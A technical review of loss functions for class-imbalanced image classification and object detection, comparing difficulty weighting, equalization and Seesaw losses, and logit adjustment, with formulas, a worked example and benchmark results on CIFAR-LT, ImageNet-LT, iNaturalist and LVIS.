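Since neither class size nor p_y seems sufficient alone, some methods use both. Jagati and colleagues multiply the loss by

Ω = (e − f′)^(0.75 − p_y)

where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. Below p_y = 0.75, f′ is the frequency π_y of the true class, and the weight is above 1. From 0.75 upwards, f′ is 1 − π_y, and the weight is at most 1. The aim is to strengthen the gradients of uncertain tail images and weaken those of confident head images.

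On a dataset with many classes, however, class frequency has almost no effect on this weight. In the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT, the largest class has a frequency of 0.046 and the smallest 0.00046. At p_y = 0.1, their weights are 1.89 and 1.92, whereas inverse-frequency weights would differ by a factor of 100. The method mostly weights examples by difficulty, and does so mildly. For a rare class, its gradient factor falls from about 2.4 for hard examples to 0.87 for the easiest, while the factor for focal loss falls to zero.

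The gains over plain cross-entropy are correspondingly modest. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 39.9%. On iNaturalist 2018, the main comparison shows a rise from 61.7% to 64.9%, but a separate test with the same settings gives 62.9%. The lower figure is more plausible, because the head, medium and tail accuracies in the main comparison average 62.5% when weighted by the number of classes in each group. On ImageNet-LT, the two results are 45.6% and 44.1%, against 41.6% for cross-entropy.

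The same paper combines difficulty weights with losses that correct the logits for class frequency. Adding focal loss to these corrections changed accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT by at most about half a point, in either direction. Adding the paper's own weight to one correction raised accuracy from 45.0% to 48.9% at an imbalance ratio of 100. But with the other correction, the paper's method scored 45.9% at a ratio of 200 and only 44.7% at the easier ratio of 100, so these results may be very noisy.

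### Are rare classes hard?

Difficulty weighting can replace class weighting only if rare examples are also hard, and on average they are. In *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-32 on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 10. They used five-fold cross-validation to measure each image's loss on networks that had not trained on it, and found that images from smaller classes had larger losses on average. They conclude that hard examples should get more weight, contrary to Park and colleagues.

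The two positions partly rest on different measures of difficulty. Focal loss and the influence-balanced loss use the network's current prediction for a training image, whereas Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty on images held out from training. A tail image that the network has memorised is easy by the first measure but may be hard by the second. Cross-validation could therefore still identify the image as hard after focal loss had stopped giving it weight, but this requires training several networks.

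Held-out loss also depends on factors other than rarity, such as wrong labels. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, with 10% of the labels wrong, mislabelled images had larger losses on average than correctly labelled ones. A weight that increases with held-out loss would therefore strengthen the gradients from both rare and mislabelled images.

Wei, Ouyang and Ye (2025), in *Divide, Weight, and Route*, argue that class size is a poor guide to difficulty. On the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT, they found only a weak relation between class size and accuracy. The network learned some rare classes well and did badly on some classes of moderate size. But with plain cross-entropy, their average accuracy was 66.1% for head classes, 37.3% for medium classes and 10.6% for tail classes. Class size clearly matters across these groups, even if classes of similar size can differ greatly.

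Their method estimates a difficulty score d_k for each class from its recent accuracy and the entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. After every epoch, it multiplies the class's weight by exp(γ d_k), where γ now controls how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then averages the result with a weight based on class size. An equal mix of the two worked best in their tests, with an accuracy of 51.7%, compared with 41.4% for cross-entropy. Part of that gain comes from combining three specialised classifiers. In a separate comparison with other difficulty-based methods, the gain was much smaller, from 40.6% to 42.5%.

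The weight based on class size may also limit the difficulty weights. Each update multiplies the previous weight, so a class that stays harder than the others gains weight exponentially, even if it is hard because its images are ambiguous and more weight would not help.

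## Reducing the push that common classes exert on rare ones

Weighting an example scales its pull and its push together, so lowering the weight of head images to protect a tail class also weakens the head class's own pull. At the start of training in the running example, the push from head images on the tail class is 45 times the tail class's pull. Weighting every head image by 1/45 would make the two equal, but it would also reduce the head class's pull from 0.600 to 0.013. Several methods therefore adjust pull and push separately, or adjust the push between particular pairs of classes.

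### Dropping the push

Equalization loss, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes most of the push on rare classes. In its main form it uses one sigmoid per class, so each class's term in the loss can have its own weight. For a candidate region in an object detector, the weight on the term for class j is

w_j = 1 − E · T_j · (1 − y_j)

E is 1 if the region contains an object and 0 if it shows only background. T_j is 1 if class j appears in less than a chosen share of the training images, and 0 otherwise. The weight is therefore zero only when class j is rare and the region shows an object of another class, so background regions still push every class's score down.

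When the threshold covered all the rare and common categories of an early version of LVIS, the average precision of a ResNet-50 detector rose from 7.2 to 11.3 on rare categories and from 19.9 to 24.7 on common ones. It fell from 25.4 to 25.1 on frequent categories.

An ordinary image classifier has no background class, so removing the push from all other classes would leave nothing to keep a rare class's logit low. The softmax version of the loss therefore randomly drops rare classes from the softmax denominator. On ImageNet-LT with a small ResNet-10, dropping them 90% of the time raised tail accuracy from 8.0% to 14.5% and lowered head accuracy from 53.2% to 49.4%. At 95%, tail accuracy rose further, but overall accuracy started to fall.

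### Separate weights for pull and push

In *Equalization Loss v2* (2021), Tan and colleagues found that the first version had barely changed the accumulated ratio of pull to push for tail classes. They argue that it overlooked the push from background regions. The second version treats background like any other source of push and sets two weights for each class. Let g_k be the accumulated ratio for class k, measured on the logits after weighting. With the settings in their main experiments, the weights are

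push weight: v_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−12(g_k − 0.8)))

pull weight: u_k = 1 + 4(1 − v_k)

| Accumulated ratio g_k | Push weight | Pull weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.3 |

Suppose a tail class has accumulated a pull of 2 and a push of 20, so its ratio is 0.1. The next mini-batch brings a pull of 0.1 and a push of 1. Without weights, the ratio would stay at 2.1/21 = 0.1. With weights, the pull counts as 0.5 and the push as 0.0002, so the ratio rises to 2.5/20 = 0.125. As the ratio rises, the push weight gradually increases. If every mini-batch brought ten times as much push as pull, the ratio would settle at about 0.78, with a push weight of 0.43 and a pull weight of 3.3.

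The gains on the current version of LVIS were large (average precision):

| Detector | Loss | All | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 19.2 | 0 | 17.2 | 29.5 |
| | Equalization loss | 21.6 | 3.8 | 21.7 | 29.2 |
| | Version 2 | 25.5 | 17.7 | 24.3 | 30.2 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Cross-entropy | 22.6 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 32.5 |
| | Equalization loss | 24.5 | 4.1 | 25.8 | 32.0 |
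| | Version 2 | 28.8 | 22.3 | 27.8 | 32.8 |

Across three detectors, the second version beat the first by about 4 points overall and by 14 to 18 points on rare categories.

Most of this gain comes from strengthening the pull rather than weakening the push. *The Equalization Losses* tests the two weights separately in a shorter training run. Without either weight, average precision was 18.1 overall and 1.9 on rare categories. The push weight alone raised these scores to 19.7 and 7.3, the pull weight alone to 23.3 and 12.2, and both together to 23.7 and 14.9. The result fits the running example, where the strong push on the tail class is brief and the weak pull lasts. Class weights also strengthen the pull, but unlike the pull weight, they make tail images push other classes harder.

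### Rescaling the push inside a softmax

Inside a softmax, unlike with sigmoids, changing the push on one class also changes other gradients. Suppose a loss puts a multiplier S_yj on each wrong class j when the true class is y:

q_j = S_yj exp(z_j) / (exp(z_y) + Σ_{i≠y} S_yi exp(z_i))

If the loss is the usual −log of the true class's share and the multipliers are treated as constants, the push on class j is q_j times the feature vector, and the pull on the true class is the sum of these pushes. A smaller multiplier reduces the push on class j, but it also weakens the pull on the true class.

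Seesaw loss, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Seesaw Loss for Long-Tailed Instance Segmentation*, uses the product of two factors as its multiplier. The mitigation factor weakens the push from larger classes on smaller ones:

M_yj = (N_j / N_y)^0.8 if class j is smaller than class y, and 1 otherwise

N_j is the number of examples of class j seen so far in training. Counting during training takes account of sampling methods that show rare classes more often. The second, compensation factor strengthens the push again when the network makes a mistake:

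C_yj = (p_j / p_y)² if p_j is larger than p_y, and 1 otherwise

In the running example, the mitigation factor for the push that head images exert on the tail class is 0.027. If the network gives a head image a probability of 0.2 for "head" and 0.6 for "tail", the compensation factor is 9 and the multiplier rises to 0.25. It would return to 1 only if the tail class had six times the head class's probability.

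ARB-Loss, from *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, uses the ratio n_j/n_y for every pair of classes, which weakens the push from large classes on small ones and strengthens the reverse push. The loss is meant to give the pull and each push on a weight vector the same coefficient, so that the weight vectors of rare classes no longer move in the same direction, away from the images of common classes.

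The table shows what the two losses do at the start of the running example, with uniform softmax probabilities and absolute residuals divided by N:

| Loss | Pull on head | Pull on tail | Push on tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.600 | 0.007 | 0.330 |
| Seesaw loss | 0.141 | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| ARB-Loss | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If n_j is the number of examples of class j in the whole training set, ARB-Loss is the same as balanced softmax. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of its softmax by n_y gives n_y exp(z_y) / Σ_j n_j exp(z_j), which is a form of logit adjustment. On ImageNet-LT, this loss raised tail accuracy from 13.1% to 38.3% and lowered head accuracy from 65.5% to 60.2%.

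In the CIFAR experiments, n_j instead counts the images of class j in the current mini-batch. Taken literally, the formula then removes all push on any class absent from the mini-batch, much like the random dropping in equalization loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100 rose from 38.4% to 47.2%.

### Accumulated gradients instead of class sizes

Gradient-aware logit adjustment (Zhang et al., 2024) replaces class sizes with accumulated gradients. Its multiplier is θ_j/φ_y, where θ_j is the accumulated pull on class j and φ_y is the accumulated push that examples of class y exert on other classes. The numerator is meant to balance pull against push, and the denominator is meant to balance the pushes from different classes.

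Under softmax, however, the two corrections are not independent. Each example's pull equals its total push, so φ_y equals θ_y if both are sums of absolute residuals, and the multiplier is then θ_j/θ_y. *The Equalization Losses* uses the same ratio in its softmax loss, Softmax-EQL, but raises it to an adjustable power.

On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, gradient-aware logit adjustment reached 52.1% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for cross-entropy and 45.0% for balanced softmax. Some of these scores come from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. On ImageNet-LT, the method scored 53.4%, below the 54.8% of Gaussian clouded logit adjustment. Rescaling each class's probabilities according to their total over the test set raised its score to 55.0%. This rescaling suits a test set in which all classes are equally common, but could reduce accuracy on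 other test sets.

The authors of *The Equalization Losses* retrained the competing methods themselves under similar settings. These are their accuracies on ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50 (in %):

| Loss | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 64.4 | 33.8 | 5.9 | 41.8 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 63.7 | 30.4 | 4.0 | 39.6 |
| Equalization loss, version 2 (sigmoid) | 66.6 | 38.4 | 11.4 | 45.6 |
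| Seesaw loss | 66.2 | 44.1 | 19.4 | 49.3 |
| Balanced softmax | 59.4 | 45.1 | 22.8 | 47.6 |
| Softmax-EQL | 58.9 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

The sigmoid method that did well in detection falls behind here, because average precision scores each category separately, whereas an image classifier has to rank the classes. The paper also concludes that accumulated gradients are a better guide than class sizes. The table is weak evidence for this, because Softmax-EQL has an adjustable strength and balanced softmax does not. A stronger correction based on class sizes might also have moved more accuracy to the rare classes.

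### The false-positive objection

The push on a tail class is also useful because it keeps the class's logit low on images of other classes. Wang and colleagues warn that weakening it indiscriminately leads to more false positives, where the network assigns such images to the tail class. Suppose a classifier in the running example recognises all 10 tail images but also labels 3% of the 900 head images as "tail". Only 10 of its 37 "tail" predictions are correct. Balanced accuracy would barely show the problem, since recall on the head class is still 97%.

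The drawback is visible in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. Researchers report both the accuracy on each class's own pixels and the intersection over union (IoU). IoU divides the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class by the number of pixels that either belong to the class or receive its label, so false positives lower it. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, ARB-Loss raised one network's average class accuracy from 74.6% to 79.7%, but its IoU only from 67.6% to 67.9%. The ARB-Loss paper suggests false positives as the reason. In *The Equalization Losses*, Softmax-EQL raised the accuracy of the largest network trained on the ADE20K dataset from 45.8% to 50.9% on the rarest third of classes, but IoU on those classes fell from 35.8% to 35.1%.

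LVIS scores can hide the same drawback. Annotators did not check every image for every category, and the scoring ignores detections of a category in images where nobody checked for it. When Tan and colleagues made the original equalization loss remove the background's push too, the detector produced more false positives. Its average precision on rare categories still rose from 11.3 to 12.5, because the scoring ignored most of these errors, but it fell from 25.1 to 23.1 on frequent categories.

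The first version kept the background's push as a safeguard. The second version restores the push as a class's ratio improves. It also adds an objectness branch, a separate output that estimates whether a region contains any object. The detector multiplies each class's probability by this estimate, so background regions get low scores even if the push on a rare class was weak. The branch alone raised average precision from 16.1 to 18.1.

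Seesaw loss needs such a branch even more. Background is far more common than any object class, so the mitigation factor would remove most of its push on those classes. Adding the branch raised average precision on rare categories from 16.0 to 19.6 with Seesaw loss, but brought no improvement with cross-entropy.

The compensation factor deals with confusion between object classes. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, the mitigation factor alone raised average precision on rare categories from 13.5 to 16.3, and adding compensation raised it to 19.1. Because compensation can only strengthen the push, the second gain suggests that mitigation had removed some push that rare categories needed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because changing the exponent from 2 to 1.5 or 2.5 lowered the result to 17.8 and 17.7, respectively.

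Equalized focal loss, another method in *The Equalization Losses*, uses the difficulty of each example to separate useful push from useless push. For a class whose accumulated ratio is near zero, the method raises the exponent of focal loss from 2 to 10 and multiplies the loss by 5. If the network gives such a class a probability of 0.1 on another class's object, the loss almost disappears. If the network gives it 0.9, a clear false positive, the loss is about twice that of ordinary focal loss. In a one-stage detector, the method raised average precision on rare categories from 14.3 to 20.2, with almost no change on frequent ones.

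### Newer comparisons

The LVIS scores above date from 2020 to 2022 and no longer represent the best detectors. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) uses it to compare multimodal language models and detectors not limited to a fixed list of categories. *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection* (2024) reported the best LVIS results of its time by correcting the logits of trained detectors, without changing gradients.

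In a later comparison, the original equalization loss performed worse than repeat factor sampling, which shows images with rare categories more often. *Pursuing Better Decision Boundaries for Long-Tailed Object Detection via Category Information Amount* (2025) lists the equalization loss with an average precision of 21.8 overall and 3.6 on rare categories, compared with 24.2 and 14.2 for repeat factor sampling.

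Repeat factor sampling also provides much of the gain that the more elaborate losses achieve. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Seesaw loss improved on cross-entropy by 6.0 points with ordinary sampling, but by only 2.1 points when both used repeat factor sampling. *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning* (2025) notes that a gap between balanced and long-tailed datasets remains despite focal and equalization losses.

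Some differences between classes have little to do with class size. In *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Pascal VOC, a detection dataset with 20 classes and no long tail. The number of objects in a class correlated only weakly with average precision (−0.17). With Seesaw loss, a ResNet-50 detector scored 89.5 on cats and 52.7 on potted plants.

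They then added a factor to Seesaw's multiplier that strengthens the push from classes with varied features and a small total object area. The average score over all classes rose from 76.9 to 78.6, and the score for potted plants rose to 57.3. The change helped a hard class by making its examples push other classes harder, rather than only shielding it from their push.

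## Logit adjustment: changing the probabilities inside the gradient

Logit adjustment corrects each class's logit by a multiple of the logarithm of the class's frequency. This correction comes from probability theory, whereas Seesaw loss and ARB-Loss start from the gradients and choose multipliers that weaken the unwanted ones. Logit adjustment can be applied during training or afterwards. Applying it afterwards leaves every training gradient unchanged, so comparing the two versions gives an idea of how much rebalancing depends on the gradients.

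### Deriving the correction from Bayes' rule

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, begin with the classifier that would have the highest possible balanced accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that image x belongs to class k is

P(k | x) = P(x | k) π_k / P(x)

where P(x | k) is the probability density of image x within class k and π_k is the class's frequency. To maximise ordinary accuracy, a classifier should pick the class with the largest P(k | x). Balanced accuracy counts every class equally, so the frequencies should play no part, and the best choice is the class with the largest P(x | k). That is also the class with the largest P(k | x)/π_k, since P(x) is the same for all classes. If the network's softmax probabilities equal P(k | x), taking logarithms gives the rule

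predicted class = the class with the largest z_k − log π_k

In the running example of 900 head, 90 middle and 10 tail images, suppose the network's probabilities for an image are 0.80 for head, 0.15 for middle and 0.05 for tail. Dividing each by its class frequency gives 0.89, 1.67 and 5.00, or 0.12, 0.22 and 0.66 after rescaling to sum to one. The image most likely shows a head object, but "tail" is the better answer for balanced accuracy.

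The same reasoning works for any other class frequencies. Zhu and colleagues show that if class k has frequency π′_k in the test data, the right correction adds log(π′_k/π_k) to its logit. If the test data have the same frequencies as the training data, the correction is zero.

The derivation assumes that images of a given class follow the same distribution in training and testing. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for tail classes, whose few training images may not cover the variety in the test set.

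### Correcting after training or during it

Post-hoc logit adjustment trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy and then predicts the class with the largest z_k − τ log π_k. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the adjustment. The derivation uses τ = 1, which in the running example adds 0.1 to the head logit, 2.4 to the middle logit and 4.6 to the tail logit.

The training-time version instead adds τ log π_k to each logit inside the loss:

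q_k = π_k^τ exp(z_k) / Σ_j π_j^τ exp(z_j)

ℓ = −log q_y

At test time, the network uses the plain logits z_k. The added term has the opposite sign from the post-hoc adjustment because training fits the adjusted probability q_k, not p_k, to the imbalanced data. This term already accounts for the class frequencies, so the logits don't need to include them.

*Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2020) derives the same loss for τ = 1 and calls it Balanced Softmax. It uses the class size n_k instead of the frequency π_k, which makes no difference because the factor N cancels in the softmax. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) reports matching results for small networks trained with both formulas on a synthetic dataset with an imbalance ratio of 30.

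Menon and colleagues expect the two versions of logit adjustment to give the same solution when the loss is convex, but possibly different ones for neural networks. The two are more closely related if the last linear layer has biases. Training b_k with the adjusted loss is the same as training a new bias b′_k = b_k + τ log π_k with ordinary cross-entropy, except that b′_k starts at τ log π_k instead of zero. Using the plain logits at test time is equivalent to subtracting τ log π_k from b′_k.

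Training-time adjustment is therefore ordinary training from different starting biases, followed by post-hoc adjustment. The two are no longer equivalent if weight decay applies to the biases, because it pulls b_k towards zero in one case and b′_k in the other. The starting biases that Lin and colleagues chose for object detection work in a similar way.

Applying both corrections to the same network would be a mistake, because a network trained with the adjusted loss already estimates balanced probabilities. Menon and colleagues warn that a second correction distorts them. In the running example, the second correction would favour the tail class over the head class by another factor of 90.

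### The adjusted gradient

Since the adjustment only adds constants to the logits, the gradient on a class's weight vector has the usual form with q in place of p:

∂ℓ/∂w_k = (q_k − y_k) h

If all logits start at zero, q_k equals the class frequency π_k. In the running example, with perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, the class-row gradients then have lengths of 0.121 for the head class, 0.115 for the middle class and 0.013 for the tail class. Ordinary training reaches these values only after the model has learned the class frequencies. The initial gradient on every bias is zero because the average of q_k already matches the frequency of class k.

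Logit adjustment thus removes the initial push to learn class frequencies, but it does not equalise the gradients. At the start of training, the head vector's gradient is about nine times as long as the tail vector's, compared with twice as long under plain cross-entropy and equally long under inverse-frequency weights. By this measure, logit adjustment leaves the tail class relatively worse off than plain cross-entropy does.

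Yet the first adjusted step is much better for the tail class than a plain cross-entropy step. With a learning rate of 1, it changes the logits on a tail image by −0.009 for head, −0.001 for middle and +0.010 for tail, and the network then classifies images from all three classes correctly. With plain cross-entropy, the first change in the biases makes the network label every image "head". Overlapping features also cause less trouble with adjustment. If the feature vectors of each pair of classes have cosine similarity c, one adjusted step with learning rate η raises the tail logit on tail images by 0.0099η(1 − c). This is positive for every c below 1, while a plain step lowers that logit once c exceeds about 0.02.

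Late in training, the adjustment can tip the balance the other way. Consider only the head and tail classes, and suppose the network's plain logits separate every image correctly by a gap of 7. The table gives the sum of the true-class residuals in each class, multiplied by the class weight where there is one:

| Loss | 900 head images | 10 tail images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.009 |
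| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Logit adjustment, τ = 1 | 0.009 | 0.76 |

With logit adjustment, the loss treats a head image as if its gap were 11.5 and a tail image as if its gap were 2.5. Tail images therefore dominate the gradient until their gap is about 4.5 larger than the head images' gap.

Zhu and colleagues measured pull and push in trained networks with frozen weights. Logit adjustment narrowed the disparity they had found between head and tail classes under plain softmax, but on some datasets it overshot, giving tail classes more pull relative to push than head classes. These networks used coefficients chosen for high recall, so the best classifier did not have the most equal gradients.

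The overshoot also explains why logit adjustment works badly with sampling every class equally often. Ren and colleagues show that when the loss is close to zero, the combination weights class j by about 1/n_j² instead of 1/n_j. They found that combining the two could reduce accuracy, so they replaced equal sampling with a "Meta Sampler" that learns how often to show each class. They still wanted some resampling because Balanced Softmax alone was hard to optimise on LVIS, where some classes appear thousands of times as often as others.

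A practical advantage of logit adjustment over inverse-frequency weights is that no image can have an unusually large gradient just because its class is rare, since the residual q_k − y_k always lies between −1 and 1.

### The same ideal optimum as class weighting

Menon and colleagues prove that logit adjustment with τ = 1 is Fisher consistent for balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy). This means that minimising the loss also minimises balanced error, given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

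Inverse-frequency weighting and logit adjustment have the same ideal logits, log P(k | x) − log π_k, up to a constant shared by all classes. Weighting makes every class count equally, so minimising the loss gives the balanced probabilities directly. Logit adjustment keeps the original class frequencies and fits q_k to P(k | x).

For any positive numbers δ_k, the loss is consistent if each example of class y has weight δ_y/π_y and each logit has an offset of log δ_k. Inverse-frequency weighting (δ_k = 1) and logit adjustment (δ_k = π_k) are special cases. With δ_k = √π_k, half of the correction comes from inverse-square-root weights and half from the offsets. In the running example, a tail image gets about 9.5 times the weight of a head image, and their offsets differ by 2.25, compared with 4.5 with logit adjustment.

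Some other methods in this report lack this guarantee of consistency, including a version of equalization loss that depends only on the frequency of the wrong class and a margin that depends only on the true class. Menon and colleagues compared these losses with logit adjustment on two normally distributed classes in a plane, one of which made up 5% of the data. Over 100 trials with 10,000 training examples each, logit adjustment came close to the lowest possible balanced error, and the two inconsistent losses did not.

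Consistency predicts balanced error less reliably on real data. When Menon and colleagues added the true-class margin to logit adjustment, balanced error fell from 33.6% to 31.6% on iNaturalist 2018 but rose from 48.9% to 51.3% on ImageNet-LT.

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, examine consistency more closely. They show that logit adjustment loses its guarantee if τ differs from 1. Other coefficients can be right for other losses. Their generalised version replaces cross-entropy with a family of losses that has a parameter r between 0 and 1, where r = 0 is cross-entropy. The consistent offset is then

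log π_k / (1 − r)

so r = 0.5 requires twice the usual adjustment.

Real networks cannot represent every function, so Cortes and colleagues also derive guarantees for restricted sets of classifiers. They bound the excess balanced error of a classifier whose training loss is close to the best achievable. For generalised logit adjustment, such a bound holds only if the logits can be arbitrarily large, and it grows at least as fast as 1/π_min, where π_min is the frequency of the rarest class. For a generalised form of class weighting, the bound holds even if the logits are bounded, and it grows as 1/√π_min. On ImageNet-LT, where the rarest class has 5 of 115,846 images, 1/π_min is about 23,000 and 1/√π_min is about 150.

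The bounds favour class weighting, but they are worst-case guarantees and do not predict accuracy. In experiments by Cortes and colleagues, generalised logit adjustment did slightly better on common benchmarks, while generalised class weighting did slightly better under severe imbalance. Both clearly outperformed ordinary class weights.

Whether a method is consistent also depends on the goal. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) proves that cost-sensitive methods lack Bayes-consistency, which is the same kind of guarantee. This is compatible with the results above if the goal is ordinary accuracy, because inverse-frequency weights lead the network away from P(k | x).

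### How much of the gain needs different gradients?

Zhu and colleagues compared both versions of logit adjustment under the same training conditions. The figures are average recall over all classes, in %:

| Method | Changes training? | ImageNet-LT | Places-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | – | 44.9 | 22.7 | 64.7 |
| τ-normalisation | No | 49.9 | 29.7 | 68.8 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | No | 50.3 | 29.2 | 69.5 |
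| Balanced Softmax | Yes | 51.1 | 29.4 | 69.4 |

Post-hoc adjustment achieves about 87% of Balanced Softmax's gain on ImageNet-LT and 96% on Places-LT, without changing any training gradients. On iNaturalist 2018, the two methods are practically equal. Even the 0.8-point difference on ImageNet-LT may be noise, since it is about one standard deviation of Balanced Softmax's results over five runs.

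The earlier experiments by Menon and colleagues mostly agree. Balanced error on ImageNet-LT was 53.1% with plain training, 49.7% with post-hoc adjustment and 48.9% with the adjusted loss, so post-hoc adjustment gave 82% of the adjusted loss's improvement. It gave 94% on CIFAR-10-LT and 93% on iNaturalist 2018, but only 61% on CIFAR-100-LT, where the adjusted loss was better by 2.1 points.

A network trained with plain cross-entropy therefore often contains most of the information needed to recognise rare classes, but its logits favour common classes too strongly. This weakens the case that the early push on rare classes does lasting damage, since the adjusted loss removes nearly all of that push in the running example but ends up less than one point ahead on most of these datasets. Gradients may still matter, because both versions learn their features from the same imbalanced images.

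τ-normalisation corrects the weight vectors instead of adding offsets. It replaces each vector w_k of a trained network by

w_k / ‖w_k‖^τ

Setting τ = 0 leaves the weight vectors unchanged, and τ = 1 gives them all the same length. (This τ is unrelated to the one in logit adjustment.) The method relies on head classes having longer weight vectors than tail classes, and τ needs tuning. Menon and colleagues report a balanced error on iNaturalist 2018 of 38.7% without normalisation, 48.1% with τ = 1 and 34.1% with the best τ.

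τ-normalisation also cannot change a logit's sign, because it divides the logit by a positive number. If a tail class has a negative logit and another class has a positive one, normalisation cannot rank the tail class first, but an additive offset can. τ-normalisation is therefore not consistent for balanced error. In the experiment with two normally distributed classes, every setting made the result worse, but on image benchmarks τ-normalisation does about as well as post-hoc logit adjustment, and slightly better on Places-LT.

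### Choosing the strength

τ should be 1 if the network's predicted probabilities are perfect. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that post-hoc adjustment gives unbiased predictions only if the network is calibrated, meaning its softmax probabilities match the true class probabilities in the training data. Neural networks are often overconfident, with logits that are too far apart.

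Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, divides all logits by a constant τ. The corrected logit is then z_k/τ − log π_k. Multiplying by τ does not change the ranking of the classes and gives z_k − τ log π_k. Menon and colleagues therefore interpret a coefficient other than 1 on log π_k as a correction for poor calibration, with overconfident networks needing a larger τ. Choosing the best τ reduced the balanced error of the post-hoc version on CIFAR-10-LT from 22.6% to 19.1%. On the three other datasets, the improvement was less than half a point.

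Zhu and colleagues studied the coefficient in the training-time loss. These are some of their results on Places-LT (recall on test images, in %):

| Coefficient | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35.5 | 28.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| 1.2 | 35.5 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| 1.3 | 34.9 | 29.9 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| 1.4 | 33.1 | 29.6 | 26.1 | 30.1 |
| 1.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 30.2 |

A larger coefficient shifts recall from head classes to tail classes. Average recall was highest at 1.3, but the differences are small, and five runs at 1.3 averaged only 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Zhu and colleagues also seem to have chosen the coefficient by its recall on test images, which would make the chosen value look better than it would on new data.

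The evidence for a coefficient above 1 is stronger on some other datasets. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, a tuned coefficient raised average recall from 79.0% to 81.4%, as tail recall rose by about ten points and head recall fell by five. On CIFAR-100-LT, the gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

Theory does not settle the question. Ren and colleagues derived a bound on test error that suggests a coefficient of 1/4, but 1 worked best in their experiments, and they concluded that the bound may be too loose. Zhu and colleagues justify larger values by assuming, as a heuristic, that a network's average probability for a class follows a power of the class's size. Calibration may be a simpler explanation. If training-time adjustment is nearly the same as ordinary training followed by a post-hoc correction, an overconfident network should need a larger coefficient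 in both versions.

### Offsets early, factors late

Like class weights, offsets can lose their effect if training continues long after the network fits every example, because the gaps between the logits keep growing. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, 2021) shows that multiplying the logits by class-dependent factors has a lasting effect.

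They analyse a linear classifier for two classes. Let m be its score for an example, with the sign chosen so that m is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss on an example of class y is

ℓ = ω_y log(1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y m))

where ω_y is a class weight, ι_y an offset and Δ_y a factor. Kini and colleagues call this the vector-scaling loss. The size of its gradient is

ω_y Δ_y ‖h‖ / (1 + exp(Δ_y m − ι_y))

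When the score m is large, the size of the gradient is close to ω_y Δ_y ‖h‖ exp(ι_y − Δ_y m). The weight ω_y and the offset ι_y only multiply the exponential by a constant, while the factor Δ_y changes how quickly it shrinks as m grows. If Δ_y is 0.5 for the rare class and 1 for the common class, rare examples need about twice the score to reach a similarly small gradient.

Kini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any two classes that a linear classifier can separate. As the classifier's weights grow, the boundary approaches one whose distances from the two classes have a fixed ratio. That ratio depends only on the factors, not on class weights or offsets. The rare class gets the larger margin only if its factor is smaller than the common class's.

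However, a small factor is harmful at the start. With m = 0 and no offsets, the gradient is proportional to Δ_y, so the factor acts like a class weight. A factor of 0.5 halves the influence of the rare examples at a stage when they should have more. A larger offset for the rare class can compensate, because offsets still work at this stage. In a simulation with 100 examples, combining offsets and factors reached a low balanced error much sooner than factors alone.

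In deep networks, the advantage of the combination is smaller. Kini and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, and on "step" versions in which half of the classes are small, all with an imbalance ratio of 100 (accuracy in %):

| Loss | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-10 step | CIFAR-100-LT | CIFAR-100 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Offsets only (logit adjustment) | 80.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
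| Factors only | 79.6 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Both (vector-scaling loss) | 80.8 | 79.1 | 43.5 | 46.5 |

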